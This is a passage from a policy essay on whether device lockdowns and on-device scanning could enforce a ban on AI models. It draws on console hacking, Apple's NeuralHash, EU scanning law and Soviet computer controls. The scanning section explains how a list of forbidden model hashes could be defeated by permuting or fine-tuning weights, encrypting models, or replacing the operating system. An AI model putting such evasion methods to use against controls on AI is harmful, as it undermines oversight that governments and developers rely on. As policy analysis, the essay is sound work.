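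The rollout also shows that a company can add a lock to devices it has already sold. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that the rule covers phones running Android 7, which dates from 2016, or later, though Google's help page lists Android 8 as the minimum. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, by contrast, applied only to new cards. Google can restrict existing devices more easily because most phones go online daily and accept its updates.

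Owners can still avoid the rule by replacing the operating system, if their phone allows it. Johnson (2026), in *Developer Verification*, explains that a separate Google app does the checking, and that LineageOS, an independent version of Android, doesn't include that app. Johnson thinks Google's worry about fraud may be sincere even if the company also gains more control over developers.

### How long console locks have held

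Console makers have a strong commercial reason to keep their devices locked. They often sell the console cheaply and earn their money from a share of each game sale. An owner who can run unapproved software can also run pirated games. *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists how long outsiders took to break into each of the first seven consoles in this table.

| Console | Year of release | Time until someone opened it |
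|---|---|---|
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | About 2 years |
| Xbox One | 2013 | More than 12 years |

The PlayStation 4 figure is based on a report from The Hacker News that a group had the console running the Linux operating system by January 2016. The median is 12 months, but a company can do far better. The Xbox One's lock held until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack (Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026)). By then Microsoft had been selling the next generation of consoles for more than five years. The attack requires difficult changes to the hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after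 release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it doesn't work on the later One S and One X.

Part of the difference may come from how hard people tried to break in. *Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that the PlayStation 3 held out because Sony let owners run Linux on it, which left skilled hobbyists no need to hack it, and that it was hacked because Sony withdrew that option in 2010. However, an outsider had already announced a partial break-in before the withdrawal, so this explanation doesn't fully fit the timeline. yifan.lu's *Why hacking the Vita is hard* (2013) makes a similar point about Sony's later handheld console, arguing that fewer people who wanted to write their own portable games bothered with consoles once they could do it on a phone.

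If that is right, the fact that the Xbox One's lock lasted so long is weak evidence that locks on every computer would last too. A general lockdown would leave hobbyists with no open device to use instead, so many of them would try to break the locks.

The consequences of a break-in also depend on how many people can repeat it. More than a million Wii owners came to run unapproved software, but few people will do the soldering needed to break into an old Xbox One. Makers can still punish owners afterward, as Nintendo does when it bans modified Switch consoles from its online services. That works because players want to go online, whereas someone running a forbidden AI model could keep the machine disconnected.

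A console maker can accept some piracy as long as most customers keep buying games, but a government trying to keep a dangerous model from everyone could not accept a similar number of devices with their software restrictions removed.

### What blocking AI software would take

The easiest step would be for Apple and Google to remove apps that run AI models from their official stores. They can do this in a day, and Apple's removal of ICEBlock shows that political pressure can be enough to get an app removed. But many ordinary apps contain small models, for example to translate text or sort photographs. Reviewers would need a rule for which models to allow, such as a limit on size or a list of approved weights.

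The next target would be the *runtime*, the software that loads a model's weights and does the arithmetic. A government could block the popular ones by name, but a runtime isn't hard to write. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one for small language models in about 700 lines of code. A list of forbidden runtimes would fail quickly, so the device would have to refuse every unapproved program. On Android, Google would have to remove the advanced flow and the ADB exemption. It would also have to examine what apps do, which its identity check doesn't cover.

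Even on a device that runs only approved software, approved programs can run unapproved code, and web browsers are the largest gap. A web page can contain the software needed to run an AI model and download the model's weights, so the user has nothing to install. Browser makers could prevent this by removing the features that let web pages run fast compiled code and use the graphics chip. Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for people who fear targeted spyware, already turns off some of the faster ways of running code from websites. Ordinary scripts would still work, but slowly.

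A rough calculation shows how much the slowdown would matter. A model with 8 billion weights needs about two operations per weight for each token it generates, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The speeds below are illustrative and ignore delays in moving data from memory.

| How the model runs | Assumed speed (FLOP/s) | Time for an answer of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program using the whole laptop | 10¹² | 8 seconds |
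| Compiled code in a web page, using one processor core | 10¹⁰ | 13 minutes |
| Plain script without compiled code | 10⁸ | 22 hours |

So a government might be able to leave plain scripts unrestricted, at least for models of this size. A model with 500 million weights would finish in under an hour and a half, but it would be much less capable.

Scripting languages such as Python are harder to restrict because their users depend on compiled libraries. Scientists use one of these, NumPy, to multiply matrices quickly. A short script can also use NumPy to run a language model, but blocking the library would stop much scientific software from working. Requiring approval for each script would block language-model scripts without blocking NumPy, but users would then need permission for every change to a script.

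Developer tools pose the same problem most directly, because compilers produce programs that nobody has approved yet. Apple gives developers certificates that let them test programs on their own devices. Under an AI ban, anyone with such a certificate could test an AI runtime. There are tens of millions of programmers, so the government would have to trust them all, watch what they compiled, or move their work to monitored computers in data centers.

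Restricting devices to approved software would not work if owners could replace the operating system. PC makers would have to remove the setting that turns off secure boot, and phone makers would have to stop letting owners install systems like LineageOS. Older PCs could stay unrestricted for as long as they worked, because their owners can refuse updates that phone users receive automatically.

### What people would lose

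Most people would notice fairly little change at first. They would lose AI apps and some websites, but could still send messages, watch films and pay bills. Hundreds of millions of people already use iPhones, and many like that Apple screens the software.

Programmers would lose much more. They may change and rerun a program dozens of times in an afternoon. If each version needed approval, an instant automated check would probably miss a disguised runtime, and a slower review would make them wait. Monitored remote computers would avoid the wait, but their operators could see unfinished products and private data. They would also work poorly for students who want to learn by experimenting and for people with bad internet connections.

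Scientists write a lot of software that only a few people will use, such as a simulation of one particular chemical reaction. This software often uses the same matrix arithmetic as AI, so it would attract the most scrutiny. Sony caused a similar problem on a small scale when it removed Linux from the PlayStation 3. The US Air Force was building a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles, and could no longer count on buying replacements that would run its software.

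Approval would be harder for small companies to get than for large ones, which can hire staff to handle it. EFF already argues that Google's registration system could help the company maintain its app store monopoly, because it shows Google which apps rivals are developing. Licensing AI software would reveal more, because a reviewer would have to see how the program worked. A state that wanted to protect a favored AI company might see this as an advantage.

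Anonymous developers would have to stop or break the law. EFF gives the example of a developer of a tool for avoiding government surveillance, who would have to trust Google not to hand over their name.

### Locks built for other reasons

Companies designed these locks for purposes other than stopping AI. Console makers wanted to protect copyright and their income from games, and Google says it wants to prevent fraud on Android. Child safety has become another reason to control apps. Google (2026) introduced a tool that gives apps in its store signals about a user's age, and governments have pressed companies to scan files on people's devices for images of child abuse.

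Each of these projects makes an AI ban easier to impose. Once a phone checks every app against a central register, a government can block AI software by changing what the register allows, without paying for a new system or persuading anyone to install it. This supports the critics' worry that a lock can be used for more than its original purpose. A store has already blocked one app, ICEBlock, for political reasons.

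But governments won't necessarily keep tightening a lock once it exists. Google added the advanced flow after users complained. Richard Stallman and Ross Anderson warned in 2002 that PC owners would lose control of their machines, but more than twenty years later most owners can still turn off secure boot and install whatever they like. The warning was more accurate for phones. This is a problem for a ban on AI, because companies have locked gaming PCs and large laptops the least, and those devices can run much stronger models than phones can.

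## Scanning on the user's own device

A government could let people install any software but have their devices check the files on them against a list of forbidden material. This is called *client-side scanning*. The best-documented design is Apple's, which the company announced in August 2021 to find images of child sexual abuse but never launched.

### How Apple's scanner would have worked

Any edit changes a file's ordinary hash, so resizing a picture would be enough to get past a list of such hashes. Apple used a *perceptual hash*, which usually stays the same when someone resizes or crops a picture slightly. In Apple's version, NeuralHash, a neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, *v*. The software compares *v* with a series of fixed directions, *r*ᵢ, and records one bit for each (a method that The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*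 (2021) describes):

*b*ᵢ = 1 if *r*ᵢ · *v* > 0, and 0 otherwise

A small edit moves *v* only slightly, which usually leaves every bit as it was.

In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) described the other steps:

1. Child protection organizations hash the abuse images they already hold. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organizations, under different governments, have submitted.
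2. Apple puts an encrypted copy of this list in the operating system, where the owner can't read it.
3. When the owner uploads a photo to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, the phone compares its hash with the list and attaches the encrypted result. The phone itself can't tell whether the photo matched.
4. Apple's servers can read the results only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
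5. An Apple employee looks at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to a child protection organization, which works with the police.

The scanner would have ignored photos that the owner didn't upload.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, then set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. The threshold does most of the work here. At the cautious rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 is about:

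*e*⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³

In practice, errors may not be independent, since people often take several nearly identical photos. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only accidental false matches, and people can also produce them on purpose.

### False matches within weeks

An early version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones, and *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that programmers took barely two weeks to work out how it operated. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had altered pictures so that their hashes matched those of completely different pictures, and had released a tool for making more. Someone with a forbidden image could have used the tool to make harmless pictures that set off the scanner.

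Scanning was also easy to evade. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment on perceptual hashes in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of the test images from the scanner. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla wrote on the blog Educated Guesswork that Apple's system also had a more ordinary fault, because it needed an exact match but different iPhones could calculate slightly different hashes for the same picture.

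Apple had planned to check matches on its servers with a second, secret hash before a person reviewed them. The two checks would probably have prevented most false accusations, but they would have done nothing to stop evasion. Apple delayed the launch, then abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to an earlier post listed in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

### The argument over scanning

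*Bugs in our Pockets* has 14 authors, all specialists in computer security or related fields, including Ross Anderson, who had warned about trusted computing two decades earlier. They object that a scanner acts against the device's owner, whereas antivirus software protects the owner. They also consider it a form of mass interception, even though each phone does its own searching. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which discourages the police from using many, but once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more costs almost nothing.

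Abelson and colleagues' other main concern is that only policy would keep the scanner to its original purpose. A government could demand that a company add political images to the list, and users couldn't tell, because the list has to stay secret. Apple's rule about two governments offers some protection, but they ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes.

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) replied to several of these objections. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson held a similar post in codebreaking at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that runs the centre. They wrote that they were not stating government policy.

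Levy and Robinson argue that an image forged to cause a false match is unlikely to get anyone arrested, because several people check a report before it reaches the police. To keep the list from growing, they propose that child protection groups around the world maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that every entry came from those groups. This would make it hard to add an image secretly, but it wouldn't stop a government from openly ordering a company to use a second list. They accept that the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones.

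They say the risk of evasion depends on who controls the device. They expect offenders who trade images to use modified apps that don't report accurately. But a child being groomed by an adult has no reason to disable a scanner that gives warnings, so a scanner on the child's phone could still help.

### European and British law

The European Union has been working on two laws about scanning. The first, a temporary rule, lets messaging companies choose to scan for child abuse material. It lapsed in early April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it, and national governments then revived it. On July 9, the Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the revived version, but rejection needed an absolute majority of 361, according to an account that Tsai reproduces. The governments adopted it on July 23, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It runs until April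 3, 2028, and exempts messages with *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The second law would be permanent. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally dropped that part, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). If the final law leaves it out, client-side scanning would probably fall outside the law too.

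The remaining dispute is about voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and signs of grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Talks in late September failed to settle this (Rudl (2026), *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). National ambassadors were due to discuss their position on December 2, and another round of talks was scheduled for December 8. The day before the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 scientists published a letter against indiscriminate scanning (Patrick Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026)).

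British law gives the authorities broader powers. The Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Before the act passed, a minister told Parliament that the regulator could order this only where it was technically feasible. A 2016 law also lets ministers secretly order companies to keep the ability to hand over users' data. In February 2025, after press reports of such an order, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain.

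### Printers that must recognize a gun

Two American states have passed laws that resemble what Doctorow predicted in 2011. A 3D printer can make a toy, an artificial limb or part of a gun from a digital design. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, compared with about 1,600 in 2017. The federal figures don't show how many came from 3D printers. About a third of the states already restricted homemade guns, but New York was the first to pass a law that could require manufacturers to build blocking technology into the printers.

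California followed in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047. Its main requirement depends on a technical standard from ASTM, a standards organization, which hadn't been written when the bill became law (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). Existing printers are exempt. The bill also includes a waiting period until July 1, 2027 (Stevenson, 2026, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*). So neither state has yet shown that such a filter works.

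Many gun parts have the same shape as harmless parts. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), Stevenson gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. A filter that blocks the drill will annoy toolmakers, but gun designers can imitate the drill's shape if the filter allows it. Printer owners could also print a part in pieces and join them. A filter for AI programs has the same difficulty, because forbidden programs do the same arithmetic as permitted ones.

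### A list of forbidden models

A government could hash the weights of every forbidden model and have each device look for files with the same hash. An ordinary hash would be enough to find exact copies, with practically no false matches. The scanner therefore wouldn't need a threshold of 30 matches, which would miss anyone with a single copy of a model, and one copy is enough to run it.

However, changing a single weight would defeat the scanner. Many people would do this without trying to hide anything, because compressing or fine-tuning a model also changes its file. A perceptual hash for models might recognize some altered copies, but an owner can rearrange a model thoroughly without affecting its answers. Two layers of a simple network compute:

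*y* = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*)

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the grids of weights, and *f* is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Let *P* be any reordering of the numbers between the two layers, and *P*ᵀ the reordering that undoes it. Then:

(*W*₂*P*ᵀ) *f*(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*)

The reordered model gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places. If one layer passes 1,000 numbers to the next, there are 1,000! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷. A scanner could undo this by sorting the weights into a standard order, but the owner could also fine-tune the model or keep the file encrypted until it was needed. To find an encrypted model, the scanner would have to search the computer's memory while programs were running, which is much more intrusive than what Apple proposed.

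A list also can't include a model that someone has just trained at home. To detect the training itself, the device would have to monitor what its programs do, for example through the power readings that researchers have used on data-center chips.

The reply about grooming doesn't help here, because someone who runs a forbidden model controls the computer and has a strong reason to disable the scanner, for example by installing another operating system. A scanner that determined owners couldn't remove would need the same locks as a device that runs only approved software. If a government has to stop those owners, it therefore can't use scanning to avoid locking down devices.

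### False alarms across a billion devices

A scanner that watches behavior will sometimes flag innocent people. Suppose it raises one false alarm per million devices each year, and a billion devices have it:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 innocent people flagged each year

Whether an alarm means much depends on how many people are breaking the rule. If there are *N* offenders and the scanner catches a fraction *d* of them, the share of flagged people who are guilty is:

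*dN* / (*dN* + 1,000)

| Real offenders | Share of flagged people who are guilty, if the scanner catches 90% of offenders | The same share, if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 50% |

The second column of percentages matters because offenders will try to evade the scanner, while innocent people will keep setting it off.

Investigators could cope with a thousand false alarms a year. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports of suspected child abuse material from the American clearinghouse in 2021 and passed 20,038 to local police, according to Levy and Robinson. But a thousand false alarms a year assumes one per million devices, which is very optimistic for a scanner that watches behavior, as Rahman and Tajdari's 3% rate suggests. Even one false alarm per thousand devices would flag a million innocent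 people a year. If there were 100 offenders and the scanner detected 90% of them, only about one flagged person in 11,000 would be guilty.

A second check would remove some of these errors, but while Apple's reviewers only had to look at a picture, someone checking an AI alarm might have to examine the whole computer, including unrelated private files. A scanner that caught 90% of 100 offenders would also miss ten.

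### Do scanners spread to other uses?

Abelson and colleagues predict that once a scanner exists, governments will find other uses for it. One of their examples is Green Dam, a program that China ordered for new PCs in 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. This is good evidence that a government can hide a second purpose behind a popular one, but weaker evidence that a scanner's uses expand over time, since the political terms seem to have been there from the start.

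The pressure to expand scanning is easier to trace in Europe. By 2020, EU governments were discussing scanning for terrorism and organized crime as well as child abuse, and several now want it to cover grooming too. But opponents have so far kept encrypted messages out of the temporary law, and may keep them out of the permanent one.

Apple promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of image to its list (SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained*), but its record gave reason to doubt that it could keep this promise everywhere. It had already moved Chinese users' cloud data to centers controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. In both cases Apple gave way to the government of a country where it did business, though neither case involved a scanner.

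Some filters keep to one purpose. Many copiers and scanners refuse to copy banknotes, which Abelson and colleagues cite as an example of a properly limited control. Banknotes are an easy case because there are few designs and hardly anyone has an honest reason to copy them. A list of forbidden AI models would have to grow even if the government never used it for anything else, because developers keep releasing new models and people keep making altered copies of old ones.

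## Soviet-bloc limits on personal computers and the technological lag

The Soviet Union restricted who could use photocopiers, whereas a copier that detects banknotes blocks only one kind of document. Soviet officials later had to decide whether to restrict access to personal computers in the same way.

### Typewriters and photocopiers

The KGB, the Soviet security police, began by tracking typewriters. Offices and shops had to give it a sample of type from every machine so that it could trace illegal texts. In *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"*, the journal editor Sergo Mikoyan (2001) recalls that the KGB traced an underground socialist journal to a typewriter at a Moscow research institute, which the director's secretary had let her son-in-law use. The journal had a print run of only a few dozen, but five or six young people went to jail for a year.

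Similar controls on photocopiers followed in the early 1960s. To copy an article for the journal, Mikoyan needed signed permission from the head of another institute. People often bribed the print-room staff to get around the rule, and when the director ordered this to stop, the bribes got bigger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes a Soviet publication that kept six copiers in a locked office, which staff entered after hours to make copies for themselves.

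Romania went further and required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, under a decree that took effect on April 28, 1983, as Time reported in *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Shops didn't sell typewriters, and owners had to explain every year why they needed one, according to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). Romania's underground press was weaker than those of other communist countries, but Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this to an unusually repressive political police, so it is hard to tell how much the typewriter register achieved by itself.

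### A printing press that planners wanted

In *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), the CIA called every PC with a printer and word-processing software "a potential printing press." People could also pass a banned text around on a floppy disk, which was much easier than retyping it.

The Soviet leadership needed computers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, hoped they would raise productivity, because the workforce was hardly growing. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which records the conclusions of a conference of outside experts, put the Soviet lag in information technology at five to ten years or more.

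Computers also threatened people within the planning system. The CIA thought planners feared that factory managers would use them to falsify figures or argue against their production targets. David Wellman, a US Marine officer, thought managers feared that a computer would expose figures they were already falsifying. In *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989), he cites an analyst who knew of computers that factories had left outdoors in their boxes for more than a year, while rodents gnawed at them.

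Some officials preferred large shared computers, which were easier to control. Soviet buyers looking for school computers asked for networks of 16 to 20 machines, with one printer and a station from which the teacher could monitor the pupils. This arrangement would have made censorship easier, but the buyers may have wanted only one printer to save money.

### The Agat and the school program

The Soviet Union's first general-purpose PC, the Agat, appeared in 1983. It copied the American Apple II but was up to 30% slower. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* put its price at $3,600 or more, well above a typical worker's annual pay, and reported that the government didn't let ordinary citizens own PCs. In 1989 a Kyiv factory introduced the IBM PC-compatible Poisk.

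The computer scientist Andrei Ershov helped lead a program to teach computing in Soviet schools. From September 1985, every secondary school had to offer a course that began in ninth grade, with about 60 hours of lessons and 100 hours of practice. Schools without computers taught a theoretical version. Ershov estimated that the first stage needed a million PCs in more than 50,000 classrooms, but Soviet industry planned to deliver only about 1,300 to schools in 1985. IBM had sold 1.5 million small computers the year before.

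The economic plan called for 1.1 million Soviet PCs by 1990, nearly half of them for schools. Around that year, the trade publication Tech Monitor put the number in use at about 300,000. Even if all of those were Soviet-made, they would be just over a quarter of the target.

The comparisons with the United States in the table below are rough. The first row comes from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). The second combines a Soviet figure from *The Soviets Start Learning Their Bits and Bytes*, by the *Business Week* reporters Galuszka, Dryden and Brady (1988), with Wellman's American figure. The third comes from David Lawyer's essay *Personal computers* (1990), which cites a newsletter for computer professionals.

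| Date | What the figures count | USSR | United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Computers made that year | 800 | 16,000 | 20 | CIA |
| Winter 1987–88 | Soviet PCs; American computers of all types | Under 100,000 | 38.4 million | Over 380 | Galuszka and colleagues; Wellman |
| Start of 1989 | PCs | 200,000 | 50 million | 250 | Lawyer |
| About 1990 | PCs in use | 300,000 | 30 million | 100 | Tech Monitor |

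The last two American figures can't both be right unless they cover different sets of machines. Lawyer adds that many American PCs were idle or used for video games, while some Soviet office workers stayed late to get a turn at a computer.

### What caused the lag

Janouch's *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* repeats a Moscow joke in which Japanese experts come to assess Soviet electronics. They expect to find a lag of 15 or 20 years but conclude that it is permanent. Writers at the time disagreed about the reasons for the lag.

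**Political control** can't explain how the lag began. In 1970, before anyone could buy a PC, American factories already made 20 times as many computers as Soviet ones, and the Soviet state wanted its own institutions to have computers. Wellman blames part of the late start on Stalin's ban on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. But Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* describes specialists who outwardly supported the campaign against cybernetics while they kept building military computers, one of which became the fastest in Europe.

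State control probably worsened the later lag in PCs. The CIA reported in 1985 that officials who feared losing the state's monopoly on information were slowing the school program. Wellman traces this fear to centuries of authoritarian rule, but warns against treating it as the only cause. Lawyer doubts that secrecy had much influence, because so many Soviet citizens wanted computers and couldn't get them. This objection is weak, since a ban on private ownership would also leave demand unmet.

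Pocket calculators are better evidence that politics was not the main problem. They can't be used to print leaflets, yet the CIA conference report noted that Soviet industry made only small numbers of elementary models, when it could have supplied its engineers with many more. The authorities weren't consistently hostile to home computing either. In 1983 the Soviet magazine *Radio* published plans for a home-built computer, the Micro-80. Few people built one because it needed about 200 chips, but simpler designs followed. *Red Clones* (Stachniak, 2015) traces a Soviet hobby movement that lasted about a decade.

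**Western export controls** mattered more for factories than for finished PCs. The United States and its allies coordinated these controls, a forerunner of the American limits on computer speed in the 1990s, through a committee called CoCom. In January 1985, CoCom let companies sell simple 8-bit computers to the Soviet Union without a license. The CIA still expected the Soviets to buy only 4,000 to 5,000 PCs for the next school year, because they lacked foreign currency and repair services and wanted to develop their own industry.

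CoCom still prohibited the sale of a complete PC factory, which the CIA thought could be running within two to three years of a deal. The ban may therefore have delayed the Soviets by several years, although they had a poor record of maintaining large projects built with Western help. CoCom allowed most 16-bit computers in early 1988. It lifted its limits on more powerful office PCs in August 1989, according to Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989).

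**Copying IBM** began as a response to the lag. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to build large computers compatible with IBM's, although some prominent scientists wanted to develop Soviet designs. According to the Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the Soviet Union designed the machines, Czechoslovakia made many of the chips, Hungary made magnetic memories, and Poland made printers.

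Copying Western computers gave Soviet users access to Western software, but it kept their hardware at least a generation behind. Copying also became harder as chips grew more complex. Lawyer argues that the Soviets should have built PCs that several people could share, with an operating system similar to Unix, instead of copying the IBM PC. That might have used scarce hardware better, but it would have meant giving up much of the software written for IBM's machines, and Soviet programmers had produced little of their own.

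Central planning was the main obstacle, according to the CIA conference, whose participants included Seymour Goodman, later a co-author of *Building on the Basics*. Managers had little to gain from new equipment and could miss their targets if it failed. Repair shops' incentives encouraged bad repairs. Wellman cites a count showing that fewer than 10% of the country's 44,000 industrial enterprises had computers.

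These problems were serious enough that Dialogue, a Soviet-American company preparing to make PCs in 1988, planned to give the manufacturing work to collective farms, because they suffered less from bureaucracy than the big factories did.

Poor telephone lines limited what people could do with a computer, but they explain little about the number of computers, because a PC works without one. Wellman reports only 10 telephones per 100 people, and the state's plan for 1985 was to automate just 55% of the long-distance network. Some of these limits were deliberate, since the authorities had cut off direct international dialing in 1982.

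Central planning is the best single explanation for the Soviet bloc's technological lag, because it accounts for the shortage of large computers in 1970, the later shortage of PCs, and the lack of computers in factories the state wanted to modernize.

### Different results under similar rules

The bloc's governments all had one-party rule and some form of central planning, and all faced CoCom export controls. If these conditions alone had determined how their computer industries developed, the industries should have been similar.

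Like the Soviet Union, Bulgaria copied the Apple II, but its version, the Pravetz 82, reached schools in the thousands. By the late 1980s, Bulgaria was supplying about 40% of the computers in Comecon, the bloc's trade organization, according to Emerging Europe's *How the Pravetz 82 introduced a generation of Bulgarians to the computer*. The Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing*, an account of a lecture by the historian Victor Petrov on his book *Balkan Cyberia*, puts Bulgaria's share of the bloc's electronics exports at 47%.

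Petrov's thesis *A Cyber-Socialism at Home and Abroad* challenges the view that the bloc had fallen irreversibly behind. Bulgaria, a planned economy, did copy a Western PC and make it in quantity. But many of Bulgaria's customers had trouble buying Western computers, so its large share of the bloc's market doesn't prove that its machines were competitive elsewhere.

*Socialist Cyborgs* (Petrov, 2021) describes how Bulgaria's attempt to computerize a whole generation unintentionally produced several hackers. One of them, known as Dark Avenger, wrote a virus that spread to Europe, the United States and Asia in 1989.

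In Czechoslovakia, shops sold no software or components, and hobbyists could meet only with an official sponsor. Many joined clubs run by Svazarm, a paramilitary organization that also hosted aviation and hi-fi fans, as *The Czech Zine Scene (Part 4)* (2017) explains. Some spent several months' pay on a ZX Spectrum, a cheap British computer, and smuggled it through customs in a chocolate box, according to Kotaku Australia.

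*Gaming the Iron Curtain*, by the historian Jaroslav Švelch, shows that these amateurs wrote more than 200 games, some of them politically subversive. Radio Prague International's *Indiana Jones vs. the Communist police* is named after one of the political games. Švelch thinks the authorities didn't realize that a game could carry a message. Czechoslovak hobbyists were therefore short of computers mainly because the economy didn't supply them, and they could use the ones they had fairly freely.

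Poland and Hungary had busy private traders. By 1989, middlemen there and in the Soviet Union were making large profits by finding Western PCs for state enterprises, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Are Freedom's Network*. The planned economy couldn't provide these machines.

Yugoslavia belonged to neither bloc and was more open than its communist neighbors, but it restricted computer imports. In 1983 the engineer Voja Antonić designed the Galaksija, a simple computer that people could build at home. A magazine published the plans, and thousands of readers ordered parts. Import rules and low incomes could evidently make computers scarce even in a country without Soviet-style controls on photocopiers.

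### The price of control, and why it eased

Controls on copying slowed ordinary work. Mikoyan considered the permits a hindrance to researchers throughout the Soviet bureaucracy. In the late 1960s, Soviet scientific articles took 12 to 15 months to appear, compared with six to eight in the West, according to a RAND study that Wellman cites. Censorship and weak computer support for publishing both contributed to the delay. The experts at the CIA conference thought Soviet leaders could contain the political threat from computers, but only by giving up some of the economic benefit.

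Gorbachev's reforms made that benefit harder to give up. From January 1988, most enterprises had to cover their own costs, which gave managers a reason to keep better track of their stock. One tractor factory bought about 50 IBM computers to do this. Customs officers began letting travelers bring computers home, and Rank Xerox planned to open public copy shops in Moscow by the end of the year, as Tech Monitor reported.

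The human rights activist Lev Timofeyev did what the police had feared, using a Toshiba laptop and a Kodak printer in a Moscow apartment to produce 100 copies of a political journal every two weeks. He had already spent two years in prison for writing books that criticized the Soviet economy, and he expected new rules to shut the journal down. But he told Galuszka and colleagues that even the authorities now said computers had to spread.

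If the estimates in the table are roughly right, the number of Soviet PCs tripled in about two years, but only to one for every thousand people. A representative of the British computer maker Amstrad told Tech Monitor that a PC could cost a Soviet buyer up to 20 years' salary. The government could relax its rules much faster than Soviet industry could learn to make affordable computers.

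## Software controls in China and North Korea

Unlike the Soviet Union, China has let ordinary people buy computers freely, but the government restricts the software and websites they can use. North Korea goes much further and restricts which files its citizens' devices will open.

### Registered apps and registered chatbots

China blocks almost all of Google's services, including its app store, so Android owners use stores run by Chinese companies. The government requires those stores to refuse apps that "contain illegal or bad information" and to cooperate with inspections, according to The Star's *Apple missing from China's list of 26 registered app stores* (2023). Apple's store was missing from the first official list of registered stores, but Apple soon began asking developers of new apps for proof of government registration.

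Developers have needed this proof since a July 2023 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Chinascope's *China Restricts What Apps Can be Installed on Mobile Devices*, the notice bars network providers and platforms from supporting unregistered apps. Existing apps had until March 2024 to register, and the ministry began its checks the next month. The rule covers every app that connects to the internet, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *China the new app filing regime keeps mobile apps under tight scrutiny*. An AI program that runs entirely on its owner's computer seems to fall outside the rule.

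Registration mostly affects people who want customers. The head of a five-person studio told Jiang that registration would raise costs for existing apps and deter small firms from trying new ideas (*China's small independent developers see local innovation being stifled*). Regulators also keep using their power over app stores for other purposes. By August 2026 they had penalized more than 400 apps and software kits for misusing personal data and ordered stores to remove some of them, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026).

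AI services have their own register. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store, as Bangkok Post's *China to require all apps to share business details* reported. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 services. The rules exempt companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. China therefore controls the answers its citizens get from AI but leaves most training unrestricted, whereas the draft treaty would do roughly the reverse.

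### VPNs, from tolerance to monitoring

The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering international internet traffic, blocks many foreign websites. People get past it with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad. Companies can lease approved international lines from state-owned telecom operators. Under rules from the 1990s, police can fine anyone up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000) for using an unapproved connection.

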